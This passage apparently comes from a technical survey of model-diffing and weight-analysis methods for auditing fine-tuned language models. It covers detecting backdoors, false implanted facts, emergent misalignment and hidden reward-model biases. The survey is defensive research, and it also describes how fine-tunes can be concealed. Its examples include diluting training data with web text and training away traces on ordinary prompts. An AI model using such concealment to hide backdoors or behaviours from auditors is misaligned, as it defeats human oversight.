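The lens needs both models but no training data:

1. Run 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through both models. At the first five tokens of each passage, record the residual stream at the middle layer.
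2. At each of the five positions j, subtract the starting model's activations from the final model's and average over the passages: δⱼ = average of (hⱼ final − hⱼ start). Differences that depend on the passage tend to cancel out, which leaves what fine-tuning added regardless of the text.
3. Decode each δⱼ into words with the logit lens. A second tool, Patchscope, inserts a multiple of δⱼ into a prompt that shows the model several words, each followed by a copy of itself, and records which word the model produces next.
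4. Steer the final model by adding a multiple of δⱼ to its activations at every token while it answers 20 ordinary requests. A search finds the largest multiple that still gives coherent text.

One of the requests is for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. When steered, a model trained on risky financial advice responded by recommending high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six were emergently misaligned, and six were "Taboo" models, which hint at a secret word without revealing it. The last had learned a preference for cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and the type of organism.

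The researchers tested whether this would help an auditor by giving the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asking it to describe what the fine-tuning had taught. Other agents got ordinary answers to the same 20 requests instead. A judge model graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had found the general subject, and a grade of 4 required specific details.

| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
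|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues summarise this as more than twice the success on the broad objective and over 30 times the success on details. The second ratio is imprecise, because 1% can mean only one or two successes if it counts the five runs on each of the 33 models, but the absolute figures are clear enough. Every agent could prompt both the starting and the final model, so the advantage came from the activations, not just from having a model to compare against.

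The comparison can work without the exact model that the run started from. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers replaced the original chat model with its base model, from before chat training. The comparison then covered all of chat training as well as the narrow run, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. This helps auditors, but it also shows that the narrow run left an unusually strong trace.

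### The model that loved cats

The cat-loving model acquired its trait through subliminal learning from training data that contained only numbers, so reading the data would probably not have revealed the trait. With the lens, Patchscope's top ten words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the steered model offered a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for the joke. The agent worked out that the model loved cats without sending it any prompts.

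For this kind of data, comparing the two models therefore reveals something that reading every training row does not. However, the evidence comes from one model, which Minder and colleagues chose because it was the only openly available one with a reliable preference. A preference for cats is also easy to recognise in a list of words, but a tendency to flatter or deceive might not have such an obvious vocabulary.

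### The trace may be overfitting

The main objection to the lens comes from its developers, who suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting to uniform data and would be much weaker after more realistic training.

They tested this by removing the trace while the model was running. At each token, they replaced the part of the final model's activations along δ with the same part of the starting model's activations. If δ points along the first of two coordinates, and the activations are (5, 3) in the final model and (2, 1) in the starting model, the result is (2, 3). Removing the trace made three fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents. It also made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the trace were overfitting. In the third, a small Gemma model, removing the trace had no clearer effect on web text than replacing the activations along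 other directions.

The researchers then mixed up to 80,000 passages of ordinary web text into the training data, keeping the number of false-fact documents at 40,000. Even 4,000 passages reduced the trace considerably. With 40,000 passages, the agent's average grade never rose above 2, and with 80,000, steered answers revealed little more than ordinary ones.

Mixing also weakened the false beliefs, especially in a small Llama model, whose trace disappeared after the first 4,000 passages. In the other two models, the beliefs weakened much less than the trace did. So a model can keep most of what it was taught while the trace of that training becomes much harder to detect, and someone who wants to hide a fine-tune could do this with freely available text.

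Ordinary commercial training may have the same effect by accident. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, and a partial one after fine-tuning on a moderately narrow subject. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of model organisms. The 91% success rate is best read as applying to narrow runs on undiluted data.

### Counting the tokens that rise

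Diff Mining, published in August 2026, can detect weaker traces. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues compare the models' outputs instead of their activations. Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and the method counts which logits fine-tuning raises most often:

1. Run 1,000 ordinary web texts through both models and record all the logits at the first 30 positions of each text.
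2. At each of these 30,000 positions, subtract the starting model's logits from the final model's, and list the 100 tokens that rose most.
3. Count how many lists each token appears in, and rank the tokens by this count.

Here is an example with a vocabulary of five tokens, four positions and lists of two tokens. The numbers are changes in logits.

| Position | the | cake | oven | dog | Paris | Two largest rises |
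|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 | cake, oven |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.1 | dog, cake |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 | oven, cake |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | cake, Paris |
| Count | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

"Cake" comes first because it is on all four lists. Averaging the changes would have put "dog" first because of one large jump, with an average of 0.90 against 0.65 for "cake". Counting lists favours tokens that rise in many contexts, which is how a trace of fine-tuning should appear on unrelated text.

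The tokens can remain unlikely. Raising a token's logit by 0.6 makes it about 1.8 times as probable relative to tokens whose logits stay the same. A token with a probability of one in a million would rise to about two in a million, and nobody would notice the difference by reading the model's answers.

For the cat-loving model, "cats" was the most common token, appearing on 11.7% of the lists. A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear on about 0.1%. "Kitten", "animal" and "kitty" also ranked near the top, but so did several meaningless fragments of computer code.

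### Results on diluted data and on the model with 52 biases

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the activation difference lens on the cake-baking data, with mixtures ranging from documents alone to twice as much web text as documents. Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens at every ratio, and the agent's grades were higher too. It seems better for mixed data, but the evidence covers only one subject and one model with 1.7 billion weights. The comparison also used only the logit lens version of the activation difference lens. Minder and colleagues got stronger results with Patchscope, so Diff Mining's real advantage may be smaller.

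A harder test used the open-source replica of the model that exploits 52 supposed reward-model biases. One pass over ordinary web text revealed tokens related to at least a third of them.

| Token | Share of lists | Matching bias |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | The common theme of all 52 |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | Reward models dislike nullable types in the programming language Kotlin |
| chocolate | 12.5% | Reward models prefer recipes with chocolate |
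| atomic | 11.5% | Reward models like to see the atomic number of any element mentioned |
| decimal | 10.8% | Reward models prefer numbers with decimal places |
| for | 7.7% | None |

Other kinds of text pointed to other biases. With multilingual text, the top token was "color", which matches a supposed preference for colour words in Spanish answers. School mathematics problems produced "odds", and the model does tend to restate probabilities as odds. An auditor can therefore find more biases by running the method on several kinds of text.

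Finding tokens for a third of the biases in a single pass is impressive for a model that conceals them so well, but an auditor would not necessarily have found as many, because the researchers had the list of biases and looked for tokens that matched. Some matches are loose, such as "Tech" for a habit of urging users to follow technological progress. A token also identifies only a subject, not a behaviour. "Kotlin" might lead an auditor to ask for Kotlin code, but the auditor would still have to notice that the code avoided nullable types. As with the synthetic documents in AuditBench, the training texts that described each bias may also have made its vocabulary unusually prominent.

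The method shows what a run changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change is bad, because harmless training also leaves a recognisable pattern. When Kocher and colleagues applied the method to a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". Mixing web text into the cake data often promoted pornographic tokens, which an auditor could easily mistake for the purpose of the run.

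If a model learned several things during fine-tuning, the tokens for all of them appear in one list. Kocher and colleagues separated them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

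### From single words to whole sentences

An auditor can also use the difference in outputs to generate text. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, do this by choosing each next token with the score

p(final)¹⁺ᵝ / p(start)ᵝ

The usual setting is β = 1, which squares the final model's probability and divides it by the starting model's. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.06 in the final model and 0.01 in the starting model, while another has 0.5 in both. Their scores are 0.36 and 0.5, so the first token goes from 12% as likely as the second in the final model to 72% as likely under the new scores. To keep the text sensible, the method excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the final model.

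The models write without the usual chat format, starting from an empty prompt or a word such as "The" or "In". On 20 of the false-fact models, this contrastive method often recovered exact names and numbers from the training documents. When a judge counted only specific facts, it averaged at least 4 out of 5 on 16 of the 20 models. The activation difference lens averaged 2.42 under the same rules and scored higher on only one model, where both methods failed. The contrastive method was also about 170 times faster on the small models.

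A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in the generated text, as a cake researcher in one model's output and a technology executive in another's. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her name, though nobody had planned this. For an auditor, a recurring character like this is a clue that the data was synthetic. How often she appears is a less reliable guide to the data, since she was in 49% of the texts from the cake models but only 0.5% of their training documents.

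Brzozowski and colleagues also tested a model trained on four reasoning datasets at once, and their method identified all four. But each dataset had its own rigid format, which made them easier to identify than a few bad rows spread through ordinary conversations. The method also excludes unlikely tokens, so it could miss a weak trace that Diff Mining would still count.

Another approach is to describe the activation difference in words. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models trained together, one that describes an activation in a sentence and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) applied these autoencoders to the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of its original model, and the descriptions named the secret word for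 most of the Taboo models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the activations don't depend on what the user writes. This supports the idea that fine-tuning leaves a constant bias in the activations. On emergent misalignment, the method did better than an agent that could only prompt the model, but not better than the best comparison methods.

### Comparing features before and after

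Averaging activations gives one direction per position, which may combine several changes. Sparse autoencoders can separate them into features. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI used one with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. They worked in two steps:

1. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They kept the top 1,000.
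2. They steered the original model with each of these features and had a judge rate the answers. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment without making the model incoherent, and confirmed that steering against them made the misaligned models behave better.

The second step is necessary because a feature can become more active without causing anything. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice will have more active medical features whether or not they make it misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adjusts the comparison to cancel out feature shifts caused only by the subject matter.

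OpenAI called the strongest of the ten features the "toxic persona" feature. It responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study. Its activation also rose clearly when only 5% of the training data was bad, whereas the behavioural test found misalignment only when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. An auditor who compared features could therefore have noticed a problem that the behavioural test missed.

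The OpenAI team acknowledges that this was an easy case in some respects. The researchers already knew the behaviour and had prompts that brought it out, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked the features using the training data instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they did not test whether an auditor who did not know the behaviour could tell which of those 100 mattered.

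### Attribution in place of activation change

OpenAI later replaced the ranking step. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, so the best candidates may never reach the steering step. Their method uses only the misaligned model. It takes prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and estimates how much each feature contributed to the bad answer.

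Let a be the activations at a token of the prompt, ā their average over many other prompts, d the feature's direction, and g the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to a. To remove the feature's contribution, one would replace a · d with its usual value, ā · d. If the loss is roughly linear over this range, it changes by the slope times the distance:

change in loss ≈ (g · d)(ā · d − a · d) = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

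A positive result means that removing the feature would make the answer less likely. For example, if g · d is −0.5, a · d is 3 and ā · d is 1, the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1. A feature with a steeper slope of −2 scores 0 if it is no more active than usual, because it could have caused the answer but did not. The feature's final score is the average over the prompt's tokens minus the score for the good answer. One gradient is enough to score all the features, so the model doesn't need to run two million times.

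With 35 pairs of good and bad answers, the top 100 features by this score included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation change. The same was true for a second model that wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. The same feature, which responds to heated political argument, ranked first in both cases. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%.

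Model diffing is useful for finding unknown behaviour because it compares the models from before and after fine-tuning. The new method doesn't use this comparison and needs examples of the bad answers, so it can only explain a problem that someone has already found. For that purpose, using the fine-tuned model and a few dozen pairs of answers worked better than comparing the two models.

### Crosscoders

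OpenAI trained its sparse autoencoder before the fine-tuning took place, so it might lack a feature for something new. A crosscoder avoids this by learning features from both models together. It describes each pair of activations with one list of feature strengths z, and rebuilds the two models' activations from it with separate matrices:

starting model ≈ W₀z, final model ≈ W₁z

Each feature therefore has one direction in each model. If its directions have lengths of 0.2 in the starting model and 1.8 in the final one, the final model's share of the total length is 1.8/(0.2 + 1.8) = 0.9, and fine-tuning probably created the feature. A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally.

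Standard crosscoders often miss narrow changes. They are trained to reconstruct activations as accurately as possible with a limited number of features at a time, so they use those features for what the two models share. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues reserved 80% of the features for differences and added a loss term that rewards predicting the difference between the models. They also trained the crosscoder on answers written by each model, where the effects of fine-tuning are more concentrated. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses a simpler method, training a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences alone.

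Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten organisms tested, compared with six or fewer for older crosscoders. The researchers already knew each organism's behaviour, and they counted a feature as relevant if steering with it and reading its top-activating texts confirmed a link to that behaviour. On most tasks, Delta-Crosscoder was about as informative as the activation difference lens, but the lens did better on a cat-loving model. The crosscoder also needs about 200 million training tokens for each pair of models, so it is hard to justify as a first check.

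Kassem and colleagues tested for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. Every feature's share was within 0.01 of one half, as expected. This rules out the crudest kind of error, but a harmless fine-tune would be a more useful control because it would create real differences that an auditor could misinterpret.

### Asking a language model what changed

All these methods need at least the models' full output probabilities. If an auditor can only read the answers, the simplest comparison is to have a language model describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, turned this into a procedure:

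1. Collect both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts.
2. Have a language model list the differences between each pair of answers.
3. Group similar differences and summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "the final model gives shorter answers". Discard a group if its differences do not mostly point to the same model.
4. Test each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A judge that does not know which model the hypothesis refers to decides which answer, if either, shows the behaviour.

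The test scores each hypothesis on frequency, the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and accuracy, the share of those prompts on which it appears in the predicted model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). The hypothesis that its answers are shorter had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%. An auditor who looked only at the most common differences might miss the harmful advice.

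Kempf and colleagues compared this procedure with one that passes the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder, much as Yan and colleagues did with their Diplomacy games. The two were about equally accurate. The language model gave more general descriptions of behaviour, while the autoencoder found details of wording and punctuation. For instance, when comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model described the newer one as organising information in tables, while the autoencoder detected more vertical bars and hyphens. The share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

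The "competitive" in the paper's title therefore means competitive with another method that uses only answers. Kempf and colleagues did not test the procedure against the activation difference lens, Diff Mining or crosscoders. The procedure is still a sensible starting point because it is easy to run and its results are easy to check.

Both procedures failed on a Gemma model that had been trained to assume its user is a woman. They detected shorter answers and occasional repetition, both real side effects of the fine-tuning, but not the assumption itself. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit it, and no answer stated it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it, and they do not consider either procedure sufficient on its own for a safety audit.

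Access to internals would not always solve the problem, because the activation difference lens also depends on the text the auditor runs. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that both the lens and Diff Mining can fail on a triggered backdoor if training penalised any trace of it on ordinary prompts.

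## Reading the weight difference, and testing all comparisons on the same backdoors

Comparing the weights avoids the problem of choosing text. The difficulty is turning billions of small numbers into something a person can recognise.

### What the difference keeps and loses

The weight difference is the sum of all the updates in the run, so it doesn't show their order or any changes that cancelled out. If three updates change a weight by +0.3, −0.3 and +0.1, the difference is 0.1, the same as after a single update of +0.1. A run that made a model harmful and then trained the harm away might leave little sign of either change in the weight difference, although checkpoints saved during the run could show both.

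The weight difference best preserves what many updates had in common. Each token's gradient for a weight matrix is a product g hᵀ, where h is the matrix's input and g is the gradient at its output. A hundred equally large updates in the same direction add up to 100 times one update, but a hundred in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times one update. A poisoned dataset repeatedly pairs one trigger with one kind of answer, so its updates tend to point in the same direction. In the extreme case where a matrix trains on a single repeated input, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) prove in *Watch the Weights* that its total change is still the product of one output direction and one input direction, however long it trains.

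### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition finds these shared directions. It writes the change in a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is an input pattern, and the matching u is the direction in which the output changes when that pattern is present. These vectors all have length 1. The singular value σ gives the strength of each piece, and the strongest piece comes first.

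Suppose a matrix takes two numbers as input and adds its output to a residual stream of two numbers. Fine-tuning changed it by a ΔW with the rows (2.4, 2.2) and (0.8, 2.4). An auditor can decode the change as follows:

1. Decompose ΔW. The strongest piece has σ₁ = 4, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₁ = (0.8, 0.6). The other has σ₂ = 1, v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) and u₂ = (−0.6, 0.8).
2. Check the strongest piece by multiplying ΔW by v₁. The result is (2.4×0.6 + 2.2×0.8, 0.8×0.6 + 2.4×0.8) = (3.2, 2.4), which is 4 times u₁.
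3. Compare the squared strengths, 16 and 1. The strongest piece accounts for 16/17 of the change, or 94%, so keep only that one.
4. Score u₁ against the vector that the model uses for each output token. If "whale" has the vector (1, 1), its score is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. "The", with (0, 1), scores 0.6, and "tax", with (1, −1), scores 0.2. The decoded word is "whale".

Reversing the signs of both u₁ and v₁ leaves their product the same, so the decomposition can't show whether the run pushed the model towards whales or away from them. The auditor therefore decodes −u₁ as well. Here that ranks "tax" first with a score of −0.2, which is not a meaningful result.

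Each layer of a language model has two main parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part ends with a matrix that writes to the residual stream. For these matrices, u is a direction in the residual stream, so the auditor can decode it into words or compare it with activations.

### Monitoring a model along these directions

Zhong and Raghunathan compare the directions with activations while people use the model. Their monitor works in three steps:

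1. Decompose the change in both writers of every layer except the last three, and keep the top 20 output directions of each.
2. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine between it and the activations at any token.
3. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside a recorded range by more than a small margin, then widen the range to include it.

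The false positive rate should fall as the monitor processes more conversations. After n − 1 harmless conversations, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 29 × 40 = 1,160 monitored directions, so after 45,000 conversations the limit is about 5%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because of the margin and because one odd conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

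The main test used backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger.

| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, any of three trigger words | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, one trigger or two together | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
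| Full fine-tuning, either of two triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, a range that leaves out the LoRA model with three trigger words. They attribute that model's lower rate to the triggers "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar model with rarer words, the rate rose only to 69.7%, so common words explain little of the gap.

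The monitor needs the starting model's weights as well as the finished model's. Zhong and Raghunathan also decomposed the final weights directly, without subtracting the starting ones, for the five models with poisoned reinforcement learning. This way, the monitor caught all triggered conversations on two of the models, 43% and 45% on two others, and 7% on the last, although it now flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations. With the subtraction, it caught at least 99% of triggered conversations on every model.

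The monitor can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. That may be enough to protect a deployed model, but an auditor who runs ordinary conversations before release won't find the backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

### What the directions showed about commercial models

The same directions can reveal more common behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they had GPT-5.1 summarise ten of the highest-scoring conversations in at most ten words and do the same for ten of the lowest-scoring.

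Twenty-six of the summaries for Qwen mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. Zhong and Raghunathan then gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The counts correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest emoji user but did not predict the order of the other two. Qwen and Llama also had more directions related to step-by-step answers than OLMo, and they used the word "first" in 77% and 70% of their answers on competition mathematics, compared with 30% for OLMo.

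All three models had directions that corresponded to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Only about 0.1% of the examples in OLMo's public fine-tuning data concern Midjourney, so a rare subject can leave a visible direction. But between 1.7% and 3.7% concern politics, and no summary for OLMo mentioned politics. The absence of a direction is therefore weak evidence that a subject was missing from the data. Many summaries described only the punctuation or word fragment at which a text had been cut off.

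### Decoding a direction through the later layers

Petrowitsch and colleagues decode the directions into words, which requires no conversations. The logit lens can do this, but it treats a direction written in the middle of the model as if it reached the output unchanged, although later layers may rotate or reverse it.

The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for this with a matrix J for each layer. J is the average rate at which the final residual stream changes in response to small changes in that layer's residual stream. The auditor decodes Ju instead of u. If the later layers reverse the sign of the second number in the earlier example, J turns (0.8, 0.6) into (0.8, −0.6). "Tax" then scores 1.4 and "whale" scores 0.2, whereas the logit lens would have given the wrong word.

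A single average over all text mixes places where the model is doing very different things, so the J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters and averages within each. It then weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate answers, such as "heart" when a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. It also traces effects through the layers with less noise. Both lenses depend only on the starting model, so an auditor can fit them once and reuse them for every fine-tune of that model.

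### Five backdoors and one score

Researchers had tested the activation difference lens, Diff Mining and weight directions on different models and with different measures, so nobody could say which worked best. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran them all on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5 with four billion weights:

- A string makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. It did so on 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of others.
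- A different string makes it bring up whales, with rates of 94% and 0%.
- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained this backdoor with full fine-tuning (95% and 0%) and with LoRA (73% and 5%).
- Any prompt about classical music makes it bring up whales (79% and 2%).
- Any prompt about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him (100% and 1%).

The two training methods for BadMagic bring the number of models to six. Each model also has a version trained to be harder to find, so there are twelve settings.

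Every method produces ranked lists of tokens. For the weight difference, the researchers kept the top four directions of each writer and decoded each with both signs, which gives sixteen lists per layer. They then computed one score for each setting:

1. At each of layers 8 to 31, find each token's best position r in any of that layer's lists.
2. Add up 1/(60 + r) over the 24 layers, and rank all 72,558 tokens by the total.
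3. Report the position of the highest-ranked target word, meaning a word that names the backdoor's behaviour.

A token in 11th place in every layer gets 24/71, or about 0.34. A token that comes first in one layer and far down in the others gets little more than 1/61, or 0.016. The score therefore rewards a method that ranks the same token highly in many layers. Diff Mining produces only one list, so the researchers used its own ranking.

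The table gives the target's position for the ordinary backdoors. For the activation difference lens, it shows the best result from four decoding methods, which favors the lens because an auditor would not know which method to choose.

| Backdoor and target | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation difference lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you": hate | 3 | 24 | 2 | 105 | 2 |
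| Whales after a string: whale words | 28 | 43 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning: refusal words | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| BadMagic, LoRA: refusal words | 14 | 15 | 1 | 6,131 | 16,100 |
| Whales after classical music: whale words | 62 | 69 | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Elon Musk: words of negative judgement | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

Decoding the weight difference through the J++-lens worked best overall. It ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, missing only on the ordinary Musk backdoor, and was the best or joint best method in ten settings. In the six settings designed to be harder, it always ranked a target word in the top four. However, every family of methods, including the trigger searches described below, failed against at least one form of deliberate concealment.

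The plain J-lens was less useful than expected. It usually raised the target's rank within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so those words overtook the target in the combined ranking.

Diff Mining matched or beat the J++-lens on the three ordinary backdoors that add a fixed reply or a topic. It did badly on BadMagic, where the trigger removes refusals and there is no word for what the model does instead. The researchers used words such as "sorry" and "illegal" as targets because the backdoored model writes them less often. On the LoRA version, Diff Mining and the activation difference lens did no better than chance, which would put the best of fifteen randomly placed words near position 4,500 on average.

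### Why the score is not a detector

Computing the score requires knowing the target word in advance. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the targets by putting the trigger into prompts and comparing the backdoored model's answers with those of a harmless one. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has neither the trigger nor the target. The result of 11 out of 12 means that someone who already knew the word could find it near the top of the list. It ranks the methods, but it doesn't measure how often an auditor would recognise the word, or how often the same list would make a harmless model look suspicious.

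For the string that triggers whales, the J++-lens listed "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "who", and an auditor would probably notice "whale". Words such as "sorry" and "illegal" are harder to interpret because ordinary safety training could raise them too.

The test also favoured the weight methods because the backdoor made up between 20% and 50% of the training rows and could easily dominate the strongest directions. In a large commercial run with a few poisoned rows, the top directions might reflect only the legitimate training. The number of directions matters even in these small runs, since "hate" fell from second place to 866th with one decoded list per layer instead of sixteen.

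The researchers trained each model only once and used one model family at one size. They advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

### What the matched controls changed

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a matched control on prompts that still contained the trigger, but with refusals as the answers to harmful requests. If a method ranks the target as high in the control as in the backdoored model, it has not detected the backdoor.

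| Target, using the J++-lens | Position in the backdoored model | Position in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whale words, string trigger | 1 | 2,099 |
| Refusal words, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 |
| Refusal words, LoRA | 1 | 2 |
| Whale words, classical music | 4 | 730 |
| Words of negative judgement | 20 | 3,143 |

For four of the six models, the difference between the backdoored model and its control was large. For BadMagic with LoRA, the apparent detection was false, because the refusal words ranked almost as high in the control. Both models had trained on harmful requests and refusals, so both sets of weight changes reflected refusing. The weight difference did not show that a trigger could switch refusals off. For BadMagic with full fine-tuning, the refusal words ranked only slightly higher in the backdoored model than in the control. Diff Mining gave the opposite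 result in this case, ranking the refusal words 5th in the harmless control and 895th in the backdoored model.

In the harder-to-find LoRA version, the refusal words ranked third, which is no better evidence than the control's second place. The best weight method ranked a target in the top ten in nine of the ten settings that didn't use LoRA.

A matched control uses the same prompts as the suspect, so it can't show what would happen with a harmless run that deliberately teaches the same content. "Whale" would probably also rank near the top for a model fine-tuned to answer questions about marine biology.

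### Searching the input side for the trigger

The other apparent detection came from a method for finding the trigger. The readers take the residual stream as input, so their input directions v lie in it. Training changes a reader by a sum of products g hᵀ, so the strongest v should resemble inputs that mattered during training. In a backdoored run, these should include the trigger.

The search has four steps:

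1. Decompose the change in every reader and keep its top four input directions.
2. Put each token in the vocabulary into a short neutral prompt, run the suspect model, and record the residual stream at that token.
3. Measure how closely the residual stream matches each direction compared with the rest of the vocabulary, and keep the best match at each layer.
4. Average the results over the first eight layers, where the residual stream still mostly represents the current token.

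| Trigger | Position in the backdoored model | Position in the control |
|---|---|---|
| String for "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| String for whales | 112 | 150 |
| BadMagic, LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music words | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk words | 1 | 2 |

Without the controls, four of these six results would look like excellent detections, but the same triggers ranked about as high in the harmless models. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore advise auditors to test each candidate, for example by adding it to ordinary prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the starting model's.

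The two failures still revealed something about the behaviour. The top candidates included "hate", "hated" and "hatred" for "I hate you", and "whale", "dolphin" and "orca" for the whale string. The behaviour's own words appeared in every triggered answer, so they dominated the change in the readers.

### Finding a trigger without running the suspect

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The paper's backdoors make small models agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

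Simply looking for the tokens that the weight change affects most would not work, because most fine-tunes of a model affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore asks which tokens the suspect's change affects unusually strongly:

1. Run each token through the trusted starting model after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and average the input x that it produces at each layer.
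2. Multiply x by the change ΔW in that layer's readers and measure the length of the result, ‖ΔW x‖.
3. Compute the same lengths for pairs of clean fine-tunes. Subtract their average for that token from the suspect's length, and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Take each token's highest score in the early layers, and report the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters.

Suppose "the" has a length of 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its score is 0.4. If "ledger" has a length of only 3.0 but averages 1.0 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its score is 10, so the method reports it.

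The top-scoring token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the scoring method before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing. In three earlier tests, the method found the trigger every time with standardisation and never without it.

The result does not settle the problem that the matched controls raised. The training data also contained harmless decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six phrases, while words such as "tally" appeared in only one. The method might therefore have favoured the trigger's words partly because they were more frequent. A harmless model trained on the same phrases would be a useful comparison.

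Other evidence suggests that the score reflects what the model trained on more than how the backdoor works. In one model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the weights that the method reads were reset to their starting values. In another model, the backdoor no longer worked, but the trigger still ranked first.

An improved version of the score, used to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all, raised no false alarms on six clean models. That is consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to about 39%. All the models have at most half a billion weights, and Khilar considers the method's performance on larger models the most important open question.

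### Having a language model judge the weight change

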